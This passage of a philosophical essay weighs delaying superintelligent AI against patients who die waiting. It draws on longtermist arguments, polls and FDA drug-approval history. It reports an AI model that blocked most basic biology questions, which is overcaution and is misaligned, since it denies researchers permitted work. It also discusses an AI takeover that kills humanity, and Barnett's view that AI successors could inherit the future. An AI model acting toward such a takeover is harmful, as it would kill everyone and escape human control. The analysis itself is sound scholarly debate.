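We impose risks on one another all the time without asking. Planes sometimes crash into houses, and ambulances sometimes hit pedestrians. If imposing a risk required consent, nobody could drive. Suikkanen argues that people can't reasonably reject a principle that allows activities like aviation, because these activities save lives and banning them would leave people facing worse risks. A supporter of fast AI development could say the same of AI, since banning it would leave people exposed to heart disease and cancer.

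This justifies imposing some risks without individual consent, but only up to a certain size. Steuwer's discussion of the roulette wheel suggests a way to find the limit. He says the person the wheel kills wouldn't have been allowed to save herself beforehand if Johnson would have lost a leg as a result, because her risk was so small that she had to bear it. She therefore can't complain that the government didn't do it for her.

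If one of the ninety healthy people could escape a 10% chance of death by stopping the launch, hardly anyone would say she had to let it go ahead because a stranger would otherwise die of his illness. We admire people who take that much risk to rescue a stranger, but we don't think they have to. If she may stop the launch to protect herself, a government that stops it on her behalf doesn't seem to wrong the patient.

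This is a better answer to the patient than giving extra weight to killing, because it doesn't depend on his neighbours having more to lose than he does. It also shows what is wrong with simply comparing complaints, which would give each of us a duty to accept a 10% chance of death whenever that would save a stranger with as many years left as we have.

But the answer gets weaker as the launch gets safer. A healthy person couldn't block an ambulance because it raised her own risk of death by one in a million, and she couldn't block a launch on those grounds either. At a risk of 1% or 0.1%, people will disagree. The answer also holds only if stopping the launch makes her safer. If a less careful developer would launch soon afterwards, she gains little and the patient still loses his chance.

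### What people say they want

Most US adults (64%) think AI is developing too fast, while 27% think its pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow, according to a poll reported in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, and about half consider it highly important for the government to promote innovation, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

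The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. This position is closer to Amodei's slower pace than to an indefinite ban.

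These answers are better evidence that developers lack consent than that the public has agreed to a delay. Only 35% of Americans thought the pace was about right or too slow, far short of the solid majority that Häggström asks for. But people can think AI is moving too fast for reasons unrelated to extinction. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a 58-year-old truck driver who was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. A question about pace also leaves out how long people might have to wait for a cure and how much safer the wait would make them. And Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so their answers can't show what parents in extreme poverty would choose.

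An average also can't show what dying people want. In a random sample of 1,000 people from around the world, only about 15 would die within two years, and many of them wouldn't yet know it. Surveying seriously ill people would tell us more, but even if most of them accepted a delay, the rest would still have their complaints.

The computer scientist Emma Pierson has a great deal to gain from faster medical progress, but she would rather wait. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, she writes that she carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother, who has the same mutation, got breast cancer at 45. Pierson was 35 when she wrote the essay, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks before. Amodei, who once mentored her, has predicted that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95%. Pierson still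 found herself hoping that OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6, would disappoint.

Pierson gives two main reasons. She thinks AI is unlikely to cure cancer soon, because researchers have limited data and can't speed up clinical trials the way they can speed up software. She also thinks institutions can't keep up with the other effects of powerful models. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked most basic biology questions for fear that someone would use the model to make a bioweapon. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker models. The US government then barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down.

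Critics could say that she gives up less than the title suggests. If she doubts that a cure would come in time, she isn't choosing between her life and everyone's safety. She says that if curing cancer were the only result of more powerful AI, she would cheer for it. Her situation also differs from that of a patient with two years to live, because she doesn't have cancer and may have decades in which slower research could help her. She can accept the wait for herself, but a woman with the same mutation whose cancer has already spread may not accept it.

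## The weight of future generations

The hundred-person example leaves out everyone not yet born. Longtermists think the interests of future people favor waiting so strongly that the deaths of patients during the delay barely affect the result.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom set out this argument in 2003, in *Astronomical Waste*, long before he modeled the interests of people alive now. It starts as an argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling those stars would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

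But galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. Suppose people could live among the stars for a billion years, and each year was equally valuable. Starting a year late would lose a billionth of the total value. Raising the chance of getting there at all by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of it, as much as ten million years. Bostrom therefore says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. The online reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out that later writers mostly use Bostrom's title phrase for the value lost through extinction, though he coined it for the value lost through delay.

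In the hundred-person example, waiting raises the chance of a successful launch from 90% to 96%. If T good years are available, launching now gives 0.9T on average, and waiting d years gives 0.96(T − d). The two averages are equal when d is 6.25% of T, or 62.5 million years if T is a billion. A five-year delay would be worth it even if it cut the risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point.

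These figures assume that humanity is safe while it waits. If it instead had a 0.1% chance each year of destroying itself some other way, and a successful launch would end that danger, the six points would justify a delay of about 64 years. A longtermist who believed this could support a five-year pause but not an indefinite ban.

### What the argument takes for granted

Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. Anyone who agrees with him for Bostrom's reasons must think it is a loss if happy people never come to exist. The simplest theory that implies this is the Total View, on which an outcome is better if it contains more well-being in total. Bostrom's argument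 also works on less extreme theories that give enough weight to the number of good lives, but it fails on a person-affecting view that counts only people alive now.

The argument also assumes that future lives would be worth living. If a successful launch led to lasting tyranny or misery, making such a launch more likely would do less good, and could do harm.

Bostrom says the argument still holds with some discounting of later years, but it doesn't hold with much. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a five-year delay reduces the value of everything after the launch by about 14%, while the safer launch in the example raises it by less than 7%. Longtermists usually reply that a person's well-being matters equally whenever she lives.

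### If AI inherits the future

Barnett thinks the usual argument for delay is wrong to treat an AI takeover like an asteroid strike. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the galaxy, whereas AI systems that did so might settle it themselves. If they were conscious and lived well, a utilitarian who counted all sentient beings equally would regard the deaths of eight billion people as a loss but wouldn't think the future had lost its value. Barnett compares this to one generation replacing another. He concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species that doesn't follow from utilitarianism.

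Some longtermists define humanity in ways that support him. Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include the AI that replaced us. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading longtermists, count non-biological descendants as human if they have at least our moral status.

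One reply is that AI might not be conscious, or might fill the universe with things of no value. Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay on these grounds, but says that supporters of delay rarely do so in any detail. He sees as much reason to expect an AI future to be better than a human one as to expect it to be worse.

For a longtermist, though, even a tiny difference between the two futures would matter. If a human future lasted a billion years, an AI future would only have to be worse by about one part in 12 million, on average, for the six points to justify a five-year delay. If the AI future were better by any amount, the same reasoning would favour launching at once, and even accepting a higher risk of extinction to do so. Most people who want to slow AI would reject that conclusion whatever they thought of the AI's inner life. One of Barnett's critics said he valued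 the continuation of human civilization more than an AI civilization that had killed everyone. Barnett seems right that many supporters of delay hold a view like this, but that doesn't show it is wrong.

Barnett agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. He thinks their interests favour developing AI quickly if the risk of catastrophe is below about 15%, but that also depends on how much a delay would improve safety.

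### A safer century followed by dangerous ones

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, grants that future people count and asks how much future we would gain by making this century safer. In his simplest model, each century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like ours, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by some fraction adds that fraction of one century's value. Even eliminating this century's risk would therefore add only one century's worth of value, because the people who survive would still face the same danger in the next century.

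Cutting risk by some number of percentage points is worth that cut multiplied by v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk in each century. If every later century carried a 20% risk, the six points in the hundred-person example would be worth 0.06/0.2, or 0.3 centuries. That is 30 years of human existence, compared with the roughly 60 million years that Bostrom's argument seemed to imply. Risk that stays high makes surviving any one century less valuable, even though high risk is usually a reason to spend more on safety.

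Bostrom's conclusion depends on what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries like ours.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
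| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should try very hard to survive it. If the danger lasted all year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and might be better off enjoying the time she had left.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but he finds little explanation of how this would cut the risk enough. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology, not consumption. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it.

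Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself could end the danger. A longtermist who relies on that possibility has an answer to him, but also a reason not to delay AI too long, because dangers such as nuclear war remain until it is launched.

### The complaints of people not yet born

Even a large and safe future outweighs the patient's life only if we add up the interests of the people in it. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, considers what follows if we don't. She argues that future people's claims on us are usually very weak, even assuming they are the same kind of claims that living people have.

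In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or fund AI safety research for a country of a hundred million people. The research would cut each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from one in a million to five in ten million, saving 50 lives on average. The research represents attempts to help people in the far future, because we can seldom change their prospects by much.

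Ex ante, each patient faces almost certain death and each citizen faces a risk of one in two million, so anyone who compares complaints one at a time has to treat the patients. Curran argues that limited aggregation wouldn't help the citizens either, because their complaints are too weak to be relevant. She adapts a test from Voorhoeve, on which your complaint is relevant only if you would be allowed to protect yourself instead of saving the other person. If a child is choking across the road, you have to help her, even if crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill you. By this test, a tiny risk of death doesn't count against someone else's near-certain death.

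Judging ex post would help the citizens if each of them faced a separate risk, because about 50 more people would then die without the research, and we could appeal to the people it would save. But an AI catastrophe, like the gas in Steuwer's example, would kill either all hundred million or none of them, so Arthur can't tell the patients that he expects anyone to die if he treats them. The citizens then have a hundred million complaints of death, but each has to be discounted by 99.99995%, because the research reduces the chance of the catastrophe by so little.

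Deciding which complaints are relevant before discounting them might avoid Curran's ex post conclusion, because every citizen's complaint would then be about death and would count against the patients'. But the same method would forbid a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant, however many passengers it helped, because of the tiny chance that a plane would fall on him.

Curran's argument may also count against protecting people from unlikely disasters. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she considers a government that can either protect a city of ten million from a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing everyone there, or treat Donald, who has a fatal illness. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives on average, but contractualism seems to require treating Donald, which Curran finds hard to accept. She suggests that a government could justify a whole programme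 of disaster protection because it would almost certainly save someone over time, whereas efforts to shape the far future would not. She admits that this reasoning would also justify a useless project if it were part of a programme that works.

The delay in the hundred-person example cuts the risk 120,000 times as much as Arthur's research. Few people would say that someone must take a 6% risk of death to save a stranger, so the complaints of future people might be relevant on Curran's own test. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, argues along similar lines to Curran but allows work against extinction if it is likely enough to succeed. A strict contractualist would still side with the patient, who has 52 years at stake, because a six-percentage-point better chance of an 80-year life is worth only about five years. But with limited aggregation,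 trillions of relevant complaints would outweigh those of any number of patients alive today.

This depends on the risk staying low after the launch. If every later century carried a 20% risk, the delay would give each person who might live 10,000 years from now only about a one in 80 billion better chance of existing. Thorstad's objection therefore strengthens Curran's, because later dangers weaken each future person's complaint as well as reducing the number of future people.

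Greaves and MacAskill reply that when the stakes are high enough, any plausible theory must let them override other constraints. Moreno answers that people can agree in advance to save the larger group if none of them knows which group they will be in. Future people can't make such an agreement with us, and we already know that we would lose by it.

### What would make extinction wrong

Curran assumes that future people can have complaints, but if humanity went extinct, they would never exist. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because someone who never exists has no standpoint from which to reject a principle,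 and the loss of civilization is not in itself a loss to any particular person. On her view, if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result, humanity's extinction would wrong no one.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) disagree in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, arguing that nothing in Finneron-Burns's theory, or in a similar one by Frick, rules out a claim to be brought into existence. But if possible people have such claims, a contractualist has to explain why couples who choose not to have children don't wrong the children they might have had.

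Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and thinks only the process is bad. On this view, we still have very strong reasons to prevent an extinction catastrophe, which would kill more than eight billion people. It might also be worse for its victims than other disasters, because people who knew everyone was about to die could not take comfort in thinking that their children or their work would outlast them.

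### Whether the case for delay needs future people

In the hundred-person example, the case for waiting doesn't depend on future generations. Waiting gives the living more years on average, and each healthy person can object on her own behalf to the higher risk of going ahead sooner. Future people make the most difference when a delay improves safety only slightly.

The table shows how much a five-year delay would have to reduce a 10% risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile. Delay is hard to justify in the first row, where a successful launch brings 1,400 years of life and four of the hundred people die waiting.

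| Whose interests decide | Smallest cut that justifies the delay |
|---|---|
| People alive now | 3.4 percentage points |
| Future people, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction before the launch | 0.45 points |
| Future people, with no other risk of extinction | Less than a millionth of a point |

A delay that cut the risk by one point would therefore do the living more harm than good in this case, though a longtermist would still think it worthwhile. The patient could reasonably ask supporters of such a delay which argument they were relying on, because his neighbours' safety would not justify it.

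Future people also matter more as a pause gets longer. If it outlasts everyone alive today, any extra safety at launch helps only people not yet born. If Finneron-Burns is right, the chance that those people will exist is not something a contractualist can count as a reason for the patient to wait.

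## What delays in drug approval show

For decades, drug regulators have made some sick people wait for treatments in order to make other patients safer, and economists and doctors have tried to measure the harm caused by the waiting. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed an approval system for AI modelled on that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which doesn't let a company sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective.

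### Two ways of being wrong

A regulator can approve a drug that is useless or harmful, or it can delay or reject one that works. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors.

If a bad drug reaches the market, its victims can blame the drug, and journalists can find the official who approved it. People who die because a good drug came two years late seem to have died of their disease. A trial may later show that the drug would have saved one in twenty of the patients who died waiting, but not which ones, so those it would have saved remain statistical lives even after their deaths. Officials therefore have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one, and critics suspect that this makes them too cautious.

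*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues that the FDA "kills and harms, on net". It bases this on comparisons of the United States before and after 1962, of the United States with other countries, and of drugs' approved uses with their "off-label" uses, which the FDA has not approved but for which doctors may still prescribe the drugs.

### The drugs that came late or never

Until 1962, an American company only had to show that a new drug was safe. That year, Congress also required proof that it worked. In a 1973 cost-benefit study of the change, the economist Sam Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

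According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman concluded that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the proportion of new drugs that didn't work. He estimated its net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year, mainly from illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

Other economists soon took issue with the study, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a comment in the same journal. One weakness is that Peltzman judged whether drugs worked partly by their sales. He reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing many useless drugs before 1962, they would have found out and stopped, and sales would have fallen. This assumes that doctors can tell from their own patients whether a drug helps, but often they can't.

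New drugs also became rarer in Britain in the 1960s, so the American law can't explain the whole decline in the United States. According to a 1985 Cato Institute article, developing a drug cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, but inflation and harder science presumably account for some of that increase.

The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell avoided part of this problem by comparing the two countries directly. His *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) found that between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. When his team extended the comparison to March 1979, the ratio was still three or four to one, according to *Regulation's Rx* (1979). *The drug lag*, a later update covering 1977 to 1987, found a smaller gap, with 70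 drugs available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States. But in the last five years of that period, drugs sold in both countries still reached Americans an average of 1.9 years later than Britons. The delay was 2.9 years for cancer drugs and 5.1 years for respiratory drugs.

But a count of drugs doesn't measure health. Britain seems to have lost little by allowing ineffective drugs, but new drugs caused more toxic effects there. Practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in the United States, reduced deaths after heart attacks in a trial. It also damaged some patients' eyes and scarred the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s. Some cancer drugs are now available to Americans but not to Europeans. Irene Papanicolas, quoted by the Brown University School of Public Health (2026), thinks wider access is generally good, but that some new medicines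 matter much more than others.

The gap has since reversed. Mulcahy found in *Comparing New Prescription Drug Availability and Launch Timing in the United States* that Japan and Germany, the fastest of the other rich countries he studied, got new drugs about nine months and a year after the United States, respectively. The FDA still requires proof that drugs work, so requiring it doesn't have to leave a country years behind.

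### When speed failed patients

A German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Very few were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. The disaster led Congress to pass the 1962 law, but Kelsey had already blocked thalidomide under the old one. The case is strong evidence for checking that drugs are safe, and weaker evidence for the requirement to prove effectiveness, which Peltzman criticised.

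The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows more clearly why drugs should be tested to see whether they work. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients who had these beats were more likely to die suddenly. Researchers enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, then gave some the drug and others a placebo. Although the drugs suppressed the extra beats, they more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

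A doctor could hardly have noticed this in her own practice, since many heart-attack survivors die anyway. The victims of a bad drug can therefore be as hard to identify as the victims of a delay, and Peltzman's sales figures wouldn't have revealed them either.

In the 1990s, tens of thousands of women with breast cancer had very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow. Early studies without proper control groups had made the treatment look promising. Some insurers refused to pay for it without trials showing that it worked, and in 1993 a California jury ordered one of them to pay $89 million to the family of a woman who had died. But women who could get the transplant elsewhere had little reason to join a trial that might assign them to ordinary treatment, so the trials took most of the decade. The results showed no clear improvement in survival. The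 only large trial with a strongly favourable result was fraudulent.

The FDA didn't approve or reject the transplants, because it doesn't regulate medical procedures. They therefore count against the argument that off-label medicine shows patients do well without a regulator. These women had roughly the freedom that the FDA's critics recommend, and many of them went through a gruelling treatment that didn't help them.

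### How strict a trial should be

Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, and researchers normally make the trial large enough to give an effective drug about an 80% chance. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines whether one standard makes sense for every disease.

The method weighs each kind of error by the harm it does to health, using data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States. It also requires an estimate, made before the trial, of how likely the drug is to work, and it counts the harm to people who get the worse treatment during the trial. The best trial has the size and pass mark that give the lowest expected harm.

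The basic logic fits in one line. Let B be the loss from withholding a drug that works, H the harm from approving one that doesn't, and p the chance that it works, given the evidence. Approving it is better if

p > H/(H + B)

A 20% chance that a drug works is enough to justify approving it if withholding a good drug is four times as bad as approving a useless one, but the chance has to be above 80% if approving a useless drug is four times as bad as withholding a good one.

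An earlier version of the paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo 2015), gives results for 25 of the deadliest diseases. For pancreatic cancer, the best rule would give a useless drug a 27.9% chance of passing, because patients with no other hope lose little by trying one. The figure is 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. For prostate cancer it is 1.2%, so the usual limit of 2.5% is too lax.

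With a 27.9% threshold, the share of approved drugs that are useless would depend on how many of the drugs in trials work, so it wouldn't necessarily be 27.9%. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 candidate drugs if 100 of them worked and every trial was the usual size.

| Standard | Effective drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, 2.5% threshold in each | 64 | 36 | About 1 |
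| One trial, 2.5% threshold | 80 | 20 | About 23 |
| One trial, 27.9% threshold | About 99 | About 1 | About 251 |

With the loosest standard, patients would get almost every drug that works, but 72% of the approved drugs would be useless. This is especially bad for a dying patient, who may have time to try only one or two. If half of the 1,000 candidates worked, only about 22% of those approved would be useless, and the loose standard would look much better.

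### What accelerated approval achieved

AIDS patients drew attention to the people harmed by delays in drug approval. Many of them protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and in 1992 the agency created a faster route called accelerated approval. It allows companies to sell drugs for serious conditions before anyone knows whether the drugs help patients live longer or feel better. The FDA relies instead on a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, that seems reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial.

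The FDA's accelerated approval pathway has produced some large successes. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) lists early HIV drugs and the leukaemia drug imatinib among them. The maker of the cancer drug Keytruda says the faster route brought it to patients about three years sooner.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) measured what patients gained by not waiting for the confirmatory trials. It studied about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, who received cancer drugs for 90 uses with accelerated approval. Early access added about 76,000 years of life, or roughly five months per patient. But only 45% of the patients received a drug for a use shown to lengthen life, and 17% received one for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew.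 Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the years gained.

Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion on the drugs, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. These figures cover only survival and spending, so they leave out side effects and any improvement in how patients felt.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* looked at confirmatory trials for cancer drugs approved this way between 1992 and 2022. Of 102 trials, 34 showed that patients lived longer. Those drugs typically got full approval after 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. Waiting for proof would therefore have delayed the most valuable drugs less than the others.

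The confirmatory trials often ran late. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that in 2022, 35 of the 104 drugs still awaiting confirmation had missed their original completion dates. By then the FDA had also given accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, on evidence so weak that three of its outside advisers resigned. A law passed in 2022 allowed the FDA to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. In January 2025 the agency issued draft guidance on using this power, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*. Companies would normally need a realistic completion date, evidence of progress and some patients already enrolled.

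The FDA has been moving towards faster ordinary approvals. In February 2026, two of its leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the agency would usually ask for one main trial instead of two, along with supporting evidence. They accept that an inert substance passes one trial 250 times in 10,000, but passes two only 6 times in 10,000. But they argue that researchers now know much more about how drugs work, and that two badly designed trials are no safer than one.

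*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials were worried about how the FDA had developed and announced the policy. The legal scholar Patricia Zettler told STAT that critics already thought the agency approved drugs on one trial too often. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that one had been the most common number of studies per approval since 2017.

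In June the FDA put the one-trial approach into draft guidance. Under the draft, the statistical threshold could also be looser than 2.5% if there is already good reason to think a drug works, and stricter if there isn't, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). This resembles part of what Isakov and colleagues propose, but they would also vary the threshold with the severity of the disease.

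### A launch with no trial behind it

The comparison with AI is weakest on who bears the risk. A bad drug mostly harms people who take it, but a failed launch of superintelligence would also kill people who had never used it. Thalidomide is the closest drug example, since it injured children who had no say in whether their mothers took it.

A regulator can use different thresholds for pancreatic and prostate cancer because different people take the drugs, but an AI launch exposes everyone to the same risk. In the hundred-person example, each of the ten who are ill would gain expected years from an immediate launch if the risk was below about 97%. If a successful launch gave everyone 60 years from today, whenever it happened, each of the other ninety would gain from launching now only if the risk was below about 3.7%, so no single limit would suit both groups.

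A regulator can also withdraw a bad drug, which is why it can sometimes approve first and confirm later. That doesn't work for a launch that might kill everyone. It could work for weaker AI systems if people would notice their failures and could undo them, so an argument for launching superintelligence slowly isn't automatically an argument for delaying an AI tool that helps design cancer drugs.

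The other big difference is that researchers can measure a drug's risk on a limited number of people. If 3,000 patients take a drug and it kills none of them, we can be 95% confident that it kills fewer than about one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the risk from an AI launch was below 4%, humanity would have to survive 74 similar launches in a row. Safe releases of weaker models don't count towards the 74, because the danger comes from abilities those models lack.

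Countries can learn about a drug from one another. While Kelsey was delaying approval of thalidomide, evidence of the harm came from abroad. A country that waited to see how superintelligence turned out elsewhere would not learn of the danger in time, because a catastrophe would kill its people too.

The FDA has proposed a way to handle treatments that can't be tested in the usual way because too few people need them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance on individualized therapies, such as gene editing for a patient with a rare mutation. Doctors would rely partly on knowing what causes the disease and how the treatment corrects it. AI developers don't understand their most capable models nearly that well, so there would be little basis for a similar exception for AI.

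### Lessons for AI

The deaths caused by a delay are real even if nobody can identify the victims. Anyone who proposes a pause should estimate them, as Peltzman tried to do for the 1962 law. But the cancer data suggest that most of the loss may come from a few outstanding treatments, so counting the delayed discoveries isn't enough.

The suspicion that regulators are too cautious is harder to apply to AI. Survivors and the press can blame an FDA official who approves a deadly drug, but nobody would be left to blame a developer whose launch killed everyone. The developer would also profit from a success. The pressure towards caution could therefore be much weaker for AI than for drugs, or the incentives could even favour taking risks.

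CAST applies more directly to AI because a model's behavior in tests is a surrogate for how it will behave once it has real power. The heart drugs passed on their surrogate in every patient in the trial, and they still killed people. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is already exposing the limits of current testing. If so, a model's good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

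An FDA for AI would therefore need better tests as well as the power to refuse a release. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours approval regulation for frontier AI but says that governments should take several other steps first. In July 2026, the US government was planning a weaker measure, a voluntary review before release, but it was still unclear how the review would work or which models it would cover (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

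The bone-marrow transplants and the late confirmatory trials show that agreeing on the need for evidence isn't enough to produce it. Someone has to be doing the research and have a reason to finish it. The FDA's rule is that a confirmatory trial must be under way before accelerated approval. Similarly, the safety work meant to justify a pause in AI should be under way when the pause begins. If nobody did that work, the pause would be just as bad for the patient as one that made the launch safer, but his neighbours would have no added safety to point to in justifying it to him.

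## What compassionate use shows about consenting to risk

Drug regulators let doctors give unapproved treatments outside a trial to some seriously ill patients who can't wait for the trials to finish. This is called compassionate use, or expanded access in the US. If a dying man may risk an untested drug, it can seem that he may also risk an untested AI, and that his willingness should count in favour of an early launch.

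### Who has to agree

The FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use Questions and Answers* (2026) sets out the rules. The patient must have a serious or life-threatening disease, no satisfactory alternative, and no way to get the drug through a clinical trial. He must also give informed consent, but others can still prevent the treatment. The drug's maker has to agree to supply it, and the FDA can't force the company to do so. His doctor has to judge that the drug is probably no more dangerous to him than his disease. The FDA has to find that the possible benefit justifies the risk, and an ethics board has to approve the treatment, though for a single patient its chair can usually do so alone.

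In an emergency, a doctor can get the FDA's permission by telephone, start treatment at once and send the paperwork within 15 working days.

The FDA must also find that treating the patient won't interfere with the drug's development. It can turn down a patient if earlier requests have begun to delay the trials. This condition mainly protects other people, who need the trials to show whether the drug works.

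In the 2023 fiscal year, the latest covered by the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*, doctors and companies made 2,398 requests for drugs and biological products, nearly all for a single patient. The FDA allowed 2,362, or 98.5%, including all 793 emergency requests for individuals.

Cancer alone kills about 600,000 Americans a year, so very few dying patients ever make a request. Critics cited in Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access INDs* say that barriers keep vast numbers of patients from asking. Most cancer requests come from academic medical centres, according to Citeline's *Expanded Access*, which suggests that doctors in community hospitals find the process harder to use. An FDA service helps cancer doctors apply, and it could expand to other diseases, Rawson (2026) reports in *US FDA Compassionate Use Reviews 'Not Affected' By Trump Policies*. The approval rate also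 leaves out patients who gave up because the company refused to provide the drug.

### AIDS and the parallel track

The demand for faster access became a mass movement during the AIDS epidemic. Activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, in 1987, and it organised the protest at the FDA's headquarters the following year. Its members argued that people with AIDS would die before the usual trials ended and should decide for themselves which risks to take.

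Some of them also worked out a detailed proposal, the parallel track, under which a company would give a drug it was testing to patients who couldn't join the trial. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, backed the idea in 1989. That autumn Bristol-Myers began giving away didanosine this way, and more than 20,000 people received it before the FDA approved it in 1991. The main trials still enrolled enough people to produce results, though researchers had feared that patients would take the free drug instead. When the company later offered stavudine through the parallel track, it randomly assigned patients to one of two doses, so the programme also produced evidence.

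By 1994 some activists wanted the FDA to slow down. The Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, asked the agency not to rush out the drug saquinavir without a larger trial. Fast approvals had given patients several drugs but little information about how well they worked or how to use them. Other activists were furious at the request. People who were dying of the same disease and knew the science well disagreed about whether faster approval was good for them.

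### The Abigail Alliance in court

Abigail Burroughs was 21 when she died of cancer in 2001. She had tried to get experimental drugs that her doctor thought might help, but she didn't qualify for the trials. The FDA later approved one of the drugs for her type of cancer. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which wanted companies to be free to sell drugs to terminally ill patients after Phase I, the first stage of human testing, which usually involves 20 to 80 people and is mainly meant to identify side effects. By the Alliance's account, the full process took nearly seven years on average.

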